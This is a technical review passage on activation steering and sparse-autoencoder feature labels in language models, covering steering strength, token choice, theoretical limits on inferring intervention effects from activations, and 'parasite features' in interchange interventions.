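A coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the vector it changes. At the layers in this study, the average length of the model's vector was about 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama. A coefficient of 10 is more than a quarter of that length in Llama and less than 1% in Qwen. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) also found that such differences between models and between layers affect the strength needed for successful steering.

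Features in the same layer can also need different coefficients. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered each feature at eight positive coefficients from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the smallest that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 23 of 100 features had reached this threshold by a coefficient of 2, 62 by 3 and 87 by 5, while 12 did not reach it at any coefficient tested. An experimenter who used only a coefficient of 2 would have called most of these features ineffective.

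The crowding of decoder directions partly predicts the steering coefficient a feature needs. Khan and colleagues measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary, and features with closer neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B (−0.546), followed by layer 20 of the 2B model (−0.288) and Llama 3.1 8B (about −0.2). There was no clear relationship at layer 24 of the 2B model, or among the features that responded in Qwen3 8B. The layer 24 result may have little to do with crowding, because the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times as hard there as at layer 22 and the text collapsed.

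Their explanation is that steering one feature also moves the model along similar directions. If two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.4, adding 5 units of one adds 2 units along the other. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as those of the other features. If they are right, a feature with many close neighbours can pass a steering test of its label partly because of those neighbours. A simpler possibility is that the easily steered features themselves promote refusal more. The researchers defined the refusal direction as the average of the features they had selected, so a feature near that average may promote refusal more and will also tend to have refusal-related neighbours.

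Crowding is also of limited use for choosing a coefficient. It helps rank features, but a regression on the geometric measures and one measure of shared activity explained at most 7% of the variation in the coefficient needed. The experiment covers only one behaviour, and its keyword detector caught just 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge found. It also doesn't test labels, because it used the same refusal threshold for every feature, regardless of its label.

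### Fixed coefficient, fixed divergence or best strength

No published work seems to compare these three rules on the same labels, but the results so far suggest how they would differ. With a fixed coefficient, as in Jedryszek and Crook's test, a label may fail only because the coefficient was too small for that feature, or pass on text that is already becoming incoherent.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, illustrate how much the choice of strength can matter. They measured how often a steered model abandons its answer and starts again. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 7.4% of texts when they chose a strength for each feature separately, but in no more than 2.7% when they gave every feature the same strength, at any of ten levels. The common strength was too high for some features, which produced gibberish, and too low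 for others. The 2.7% is only about six texts out of 226, but the gap is too large to be chance alone.

Fixing the KL divergence corrects for much of this. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the divergence under weak steering is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$, where the variance is over the tokens the model predicts. A feature with a quarter of the variance therefore gets twice the coefficient $\alpha$. But two features with the same divergence may be at different stages of their sweeps. One may be promoting many words on a theme while the other already makes the model repeat a single word. Testing at a single divergence would also miss a change like the one in the disclaimer feature, which is visible only across several strengths and both signs.

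FADE uses the best strength for each feature, which allows for differences between features but can't distinguish a label that holds over a wide range of strengths from one that holds at a single strength. Scoring the label at several fixed divergences, and reporting a measure of repeated phrases with each score, would show the difference but would require more text.

McKenzie and colleagues set each feature's strength so that the model's first attempt at an answer scores about 30 out of 100 for relevance. This equalises the disturbance across features over a whole answer, whereas a KL target usually covers one token.

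### When the model recovers

McKenzie and colleagues steered throughout each answer, using features unrelated to the question. In one example, they asked the model to explain how to calculate probability while they amplified a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation. Llama 3.3 70B restarted successfully in this way in 3.8% of texts, and four smaller models did so in under 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 texts.

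The model can correct itself just from reading the off-topic text, without detecting the steering. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the first 500 to 2,000 characters of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did on the same prompts. It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. Under continued steering, text after a natural correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 when the model continued from an unsteered, on-topic passage of the same length.

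Many of these off-topic openings were at least 500 characters long, or roughly 100 tokens. The intervention score uses eight tokens and the choice test 25, so both would normally end before any recovery. Prompts such as "I think" also give the model no question to return to. Recovery matters more for benchmarks like AxBench, where the model answers an instruction. A recovered answer contains both the concept and a response to the instruction, so AxBench might score it higher than an answer that stays on the concept. Recoveries are currently so rare that this would barely change an average score, although the count includes only those the model states explicitly. A prompt telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of texts with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, so the wording of an instruction can change how long a feature's effect lasts.

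### Which tokens to steer

Most steering methods, according to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), either change a single position or apply the same coefficient at every position they change. Paulo and colleagues steer from the last prompt token onwards, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer the whole prompt as well. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, show that this choice changes what a coefficient means. Later tokens read earlier ones through attention, so a strong push at one position can imitate weak pushes at many. For one attention head, they derive the single-token strength that best matches strength $\lambda$ at a set of positions $S$:

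$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$, and $j$ is the position steered when only one token is steered. Suppose the experimenter steers 128 tokens with strength 0.1. The matching strength for one token is 12.8 if all 128 receive equal attention, but only 0.4 if that token receives a quarter of their total attention.

In four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families, steering only the last prompt token or a span of five tokens often produced much of the effect of steering every token, with less damage to accuracy on other tasks. In one case, steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry" and refuse a dangerous request. Such brief steering could even change the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning. The steering vectors were again averages over example texts, so SAE features may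 behave differently.

Zhu and Zhu can't tell whether the effect persists because of changes inside the model or because the model continues what it has already written. The same uncertainty applies to tests of labels. If steering a feature makes the first sentence mention war, the next ten sentences may discuss war only because the first one did, and they would then add little independent evidence for the label. Giving the steered opening to an unsteered model, as McKenzie and colleagues did for another purpose, would show how much of the later text the opening explains.

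Steering every token also degrades the text. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), it roughly doubled a measure of how unpredictable Llama 3.1 8B's text was, from 23.0 to 48.6, and raised the rate of repeated phrases from 0.01 to 0.12. Selective steering at its lightest setting raised these only to 27.2 and 0.03. The effect of steering can last even when few tokens are steered. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model only at paragraph breaks, about 3% to 5% of its tokens, and found no decline in the effect over long answers.

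The choice of which tokens to steer also affects how well a predicted effect matches the measured one. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, estimated how important each SAE feature was for the sentiment of a sentence from the feature's activity on the last token. In GPT-2 small, steering only that token produced effects that agreed better with these estimates than steering every token did, though the best correlation was only 0.28. A label written from the tokens that activate a feature is similarly local, so steering the feature at every token tests a broader claim.

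Steering strength can also change the length of the text. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high coefficients. A judge who reads whole answers would have almost three times as much text in which to find the concept, so the paper restricts its other measurements to the first 50 tokens.

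## What theory says about inferring effects from activations

In the experiments so far, labels written from activating text sometimes predicted the effect of steering and sometimes did not. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that records of a model's activations and outputs on ordinary prompts do not, in general, determine even the first-order effect of an intervention, which is the effect of a tiny push scaled up in proportion. Labels based on such records are therefore not guaranteed to predict the effect of steering.

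### Two functions that fit the same data

Suppose a model's vector has only two entries, $x$ and $y$, and the later layers turn it into one number, such as the log-probability of "war". A researcher has collected a set of passages, and $y$ is 0 in all of them. The later layers might compute $F = x$ or $G = x + 5y$. Both give the same output on every passage, so any correlation or score calculated from the data is also the same. But if the researcher steers by adding 1 to $y$, the output stays the same under $F$ and rises by 5 under $G$. Replacing the 5 with −5 or 5,000 would change the effect of steering without changing the data.

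The same problem arises when $y$ varies but always equals $x$, as with two features that are always equally active. The functions $x$ and $6x - 5y$ then agree on all the data, but raising $y$ alone by 1 leaves the first unchanged and lowers the second by 5. Steering often makes this kind of change, strengthening one feature while leaving related ones as they were.

Guo and colleagues state the general result for a quantity they call intervention attribution:

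$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the model's activity at every token position after the first, $\Delta(h)$ is the change the experimenter makes, and the gradient $\nabla F$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of $h$. In the first example, the gradient is (1, 0) for $F$ and (1, 5) for $G$, so adding (0, 1) gives attributions of 0 and 5.

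The proof assumes that a fixed, smooth function turns the activations into the output. It also assumes that adding any linear function to a candidate for this function gives another candidate. Finally, it requires the average change to have a component that no combination of differences between observed activations can reproduce. Under these conditions, the data are compatible with any value of the attribution, positive or negative, and with any value of the intervention's full effect.

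The second assumption is too permissive, because a log-probability can't exceed zero and adding a steep linear function would eventually break that limit. But respecting the limit doesn't make the prediction valid. With a finite set of passages, one could instead add a small ripple that is zero at every observed point and as steep there as one likes.

The third assumption depends on how much data there is. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group had more than 11 prompts. The differences between 11 points span at most 10 dimensions, while Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 at each position. As expected, almost all of a typical steering vector lay outside the observed span. Across millions of varied passages, the differences might well span every dimension at a given position, and then this proof would not apply. Strong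 steering would still be a problem, since it often pushes a feature beyond any value it reaches on ordinary text, where the data don't determine the output.

### Three reasons a probe gets the effect wrong

Someone with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient directly, with one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues use this to study a common shortcut, the linear probe. Their probe fits a straight line relating the output to the vector's component along a feature's decoder direction at the last token of the prompt. Multiplying the slope of that line by the average change in this component gives a predicted effect, $\rho$. They proved that its error splits exactly into three terms:

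$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The Stein residual, $s$, arises when the output is not a straight-line function of the activations. Suppose a feature's activity must pass some threshold before the model answers "Turkish", and every prompt is either well below the threshold or well above it. The probe fits a steep line through the two groups. Slightly changing the feature's activity on any of these prompts would barely affect the answer, because the response is flat on both sides of the threshold.

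The omitted-variable term, $c$, appears when the probe and the intervention involve different parts of the activity. In the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a feature might be active on "Turkey" and inactive on "speak". A probe that reads only the last token would predict that removing the feature has no effect, even if the answer depends on it. The term can also make the predicted effect too large. If two features always rise together and only one affects the output, a probe on the other will predict that changing it produces the whole effect.

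The edit-gradient covariance, $e$, matters for ablation, where the size of the change varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a feature has an activity of 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and the output depends on it only on that one prompt, with a slope of 0.5. To first order, ablating the feature changes the output by −0.5 on average. Multiplying the average activity of 1 by the average slope of 0.05 would give −0.05, which is ten times too small. For steering with a fixed coefficient, the covariance is zero because the change is the same on every prompt.

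### Testing both predictions by ablation

Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using one SAE for each of four models. They ablated features one at a time on prompts from eleven tasks, including capital cities, antonyms and simple arithmetic, and compared the effect on the log-probability of the right answer with the two predictions. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

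| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe scores below chance mostly because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last token. A separate breakdown covers 331 feature-task pairs in which neither the probe nor the gradient predicted a negligible effect, and the two had the same sign in 217 of them (66%). So when the probe does predict an effect, its sign is probably somewhat better than chance. The sizes it predicts are still poor, typically 7 to 11 times the gradient's when the signs agree.

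The last-token probe is easy to fault because SAE features are active on few tokens and may be inactive on the last one. Guo and colleagues also averaged a feature's activity over the whole prompt. This nearly eliminated predictions of zero, but the predicted sign still disagreed with the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

In one example from Gemma 2 9B, a feature with a strong statistical score had a weak effect. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A method that scores features by how well their activity predicts the output ranked this feature first of 39, but ablating it raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the model's activity only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results closely. The researchers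 picked this example with a rule that required the features chosen by gradient to have the larger effect, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap when they instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features once by the similarity between each feature's decoder direction and a probe for truth, and once using gradients. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating features from both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features from the probe's list alone and 1% for random features.

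Some of that advantage is built in, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their large gradients. When they ranked the features on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Better use of activation data also improved guesses about effects, even without a guarantee. Choosing features by how active they were as well as by their similarity to the probe raised the share of changed answers from 6.1% to 17.6%.

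### Gradients and realistic steering strengths

A gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small push, but steering usually applies a large one. Guo and colleagues first steered so gently that the answer's probability typically changed by less than 0.1%. The gradient had the right sign for all 380 feature-task pairs, and its size was almost exactly right. This agreement mainly confirms that they computed the gradient correctly.

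They then steered other features by adding an amount equal to the feature's highest observed activation. The gradient still had the right sign for about 95% to 98% of pairs, but it was off by more than half its value for 4% to 24%, depending on the model. At five times the highest activation, it was off by that much for 65% to 74%. With larger pushes, the gradient also became a poor predictor of which feature would have the largest effect per unit of steering. It identified the right feature in all 28 combinations of model and task for small pushes, in 16 at the highest activation, and in 5 at five times that level. Random guessing would be right in 3.3 on average. The Claude experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge feature used ten times the highest activation.

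The error in a gradient estimate grows with steering strength because the part of the effect that the gradient omits grows faster than the part it captures. Suppose that at some strength the first-order part is 0.20 and the second-order part is −0.05. The true effect is 0.15, so the gradient estimate of 0.20 is too high by a third. At five times the strength, the first-order part is 1.00 and the second-order part, which grows with the square of the strength, is −1.25. The gradient estimate is now a rise of 1.00, but the output falls by 0.25.

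The steering tests of Guo and colleagues would miss this error because they steer by the same amount in both directions and take half the difference between the results. In the example, steering the other way changes the output by −1.00 − 1.25 = −2.25. Half the difference between −0.25 and −2.25 is 1.00, which is what the gradient predicted. Their figures for strong steering therefore probably overstate how well the gradient predicts the effect of steering in one direction.

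Their ablation results don't have this problem, but a gradient doesn't always predict the effect of ablation better than a probe does. In one of their worked examples, a feature's activity is 0 or 2, equally often, and the output is $x^2/4$. The gradient predicts that ablating the feature lowers the output by 1 on average, and the probe predicts 0.5. The output falls from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and doesn't change on the rest, an average drop of 0.5, so the probe is right. Guo and colleagues prove that the probe fails to measure first-order effects, but only experiments can show which method better predicts the effect of a change of realistic size.

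In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the gradient's error to the way later layers respond to the change, rather than to curvature at the component being changed. They propose using the ratio of the estimated second-order part to the first-order part as a warning sign. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the prediction. In the example above, the ratio is 0.25 at the lower strength and 1.25 at the higher one. They also correct the prediction by adding the second-order part, or split a large change into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. They leave SAE features, whose encoders add another source of curvature, to future work.

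### What this means for labels

A procedure that used only activations and outputs would produce the same label whether the later layers computed $F$ or $G$. Steering has different effects in the two cases, so a label that predicted a definite effect would be wrong in at least one of them. More passages of the same kind wouldn't help.

An explainer model can use what it has learned about language as well as the activations. Given passages about competition between companies, it might connect them with phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" and predict that the feature promotes "war". The model under study learned from similar text, so such predictions should often be right. That would fit the high choice-test scores of activation-based labels in Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream. The proof doesn't contradict this, but it means that the explainer's success depends on assumptions about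 what models tend to learn. Those assumptions are most likely to fail for features with unusual effects.

The proof allows explainers to see the model's predicted probabilities, but in practice they usually see only passages and activation strengths. The words that follow an activating token give some indication of what the model was predicting there, although the model may have assigned them a low probability.

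The result doesn't cover most output-centric labels, because they rest on different evidence. The vocabulary projection uses the model's weights, and token-change lists come from actual interventions. Gradients could provide a third source. Differentiating all the logits along a feature's decoder direction would give a token-change list for very weak steering, but, like other gradient estimates, the list would be less reliable at higher strengths.

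Guo and colleagues also didn't test labels. The output in their experiments was the probability of one known answer, but a label has to describe text that could be about anything. Knowing that a feature makes "Turkish" more likely after one kind of prompt doesn't let us predict what the model would write after "I think".

### Parasite features

Inferring how a model normally works from a successful intervention can also fail. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied a method that looks for a direction in a model's activations that plays the role of a variable in a hypothesised algorithm. Like the GPT-2 experiments of Huang and colleagues, the method tests whether swapping values between prompts changes the output as predicted. Unlike those experiments, it learns the direction by searching for one that makes the swaps succeed.

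Sutter and colleagues begin by imagining a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". They add a neuron that is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Now suppose the search chooses a direction halfway between the gender and number neurons. Suppose also that the model writes "are" when the number component is above 0, and that this component is −0.5 after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". The second prompt's gender component is 2 higher than the first's. Changing the first prompt's value along the chosen direction to match the second's adds 1 to both its gender and number components. Its number component becomes 0.5, so the model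 writes "are" after "The man next to the counter". This makes it seem that a feminine subject leads the model to use a plural verb, although the model never uses gender in this way.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates the inputs to one that steers the output, even though the two are unrelated in the model's normal computation. In general, such a swap has the form

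$$h' = h_{\mathrm{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\mathrm{source}} - h_{\mathrm{base}})\big)\,w$$

where $r$ is the direction the method reads from and $w$ is the direction it writes to. They proved that a suitable pair exists whenever the inputs form two groups that are far enough apart relative to the spread within each. The swap then crosses the threshold for a different output when the prompts come from different groups, and stays on the same side when they come from the same group. This works even if the separating and steering directions are perpendicular. If $r$ and $w$ have to be the same, as in the diagonal example, the conditions are stricter.

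To pass the full test, the model's ordinary behaviour must also match the hypothesised algorithm before any values are replaced. The proof assumes that it does. The gender example fails this condition because replacing a value from a sentence about a woman with an identical one would leave the verb singular, where the algorithm gives a plural. Two-digit addition meets the condition, so it is the more worrying case.

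### Verb agreement and addition in real models

Sutter and colleagues found the gender-to-number effect in Pythia 1B without modifying the model's activations. In the two-dimensional space that the method learned, one direction separated sentences by gender and a perpendicular direction controlled the verb. When they repeated the experiment with a real dependency, the subject's number controlling the verb, the two directions largely coincided.

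For addition problems, the hypothesised variable is the carried 1, which researchers had seriously proposed as something models use. Llama 3.1 8B correctly adds 27 and 64 to get 91. Inserting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 81, and the learned direction reliably produces such changes. But removing the whole two-dimensional space in which the method operated lowered the model's accuracy on such sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at about 99.1%.

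That is strong evidence that the model doesn't depend on this space to carry, though not proof, because later layers can sometimes compensate for a missing part. In a second experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the method to use the carry information to change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Addition doesn't involve a carry that changes the answer by 3, for example, so this also suggests that the method's success with 10 doesn't show that a change of 10 is special. In another test, they made the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether Llama called the review positive or negative.

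Deciding whether two directions are unrelated takes judgement. Sutter and colleagues give no exact definition and rely partly on what a competent model should be doing. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a similar illusion, in which a swap worked by activating a normally dormant direction, and called such results misleading. Wu and colleagues replied that using activity the model normally ignores is not in itself a fault.

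### Whether SAE features can be parasites

An SAE feature also has separate directions for reading and writing. Sutter and colleagues suggest that an SAE could merge a separating direction and an unrelated steering direction into one feature, but didn't test this. It seems less likely than in their experiments, because their method is trained directly to make the swaps succeed, while an SAE is trained to reconstruct the model's activity. A feature that was active on feminine subjects and wrote the plural direction would make the reconstruction worse whenever the subject was one woman. The risk is greater where the two properties usually occur together in the training text.

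A label can create the same false connection even if the SAE doesn't. Suppose a feature is active on business news, amplifying it produces talk of war, and its label is "turns business news into talk of conflict". The label could pass an input-side test and a steering test and still be wrong about what the model does with business news, because the feature might have no noticeable effect there at its normal strength. Ablating the feature on business news would test the connection.

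Steering may also fail to show that a particular direction is responsible for an effect. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) proved that, to a first-order approximation, adding any direction the output doesn't respond to to a steering vector leaves its effect unchanged. Across two models and five traits, such as formality and politeness, adding a random perpendicular vector made little difference to the text. This is modest evidence, because most random directions have little effect anyway. In another comparison, two sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions gave similar scores, which could also happen if neither steered well.
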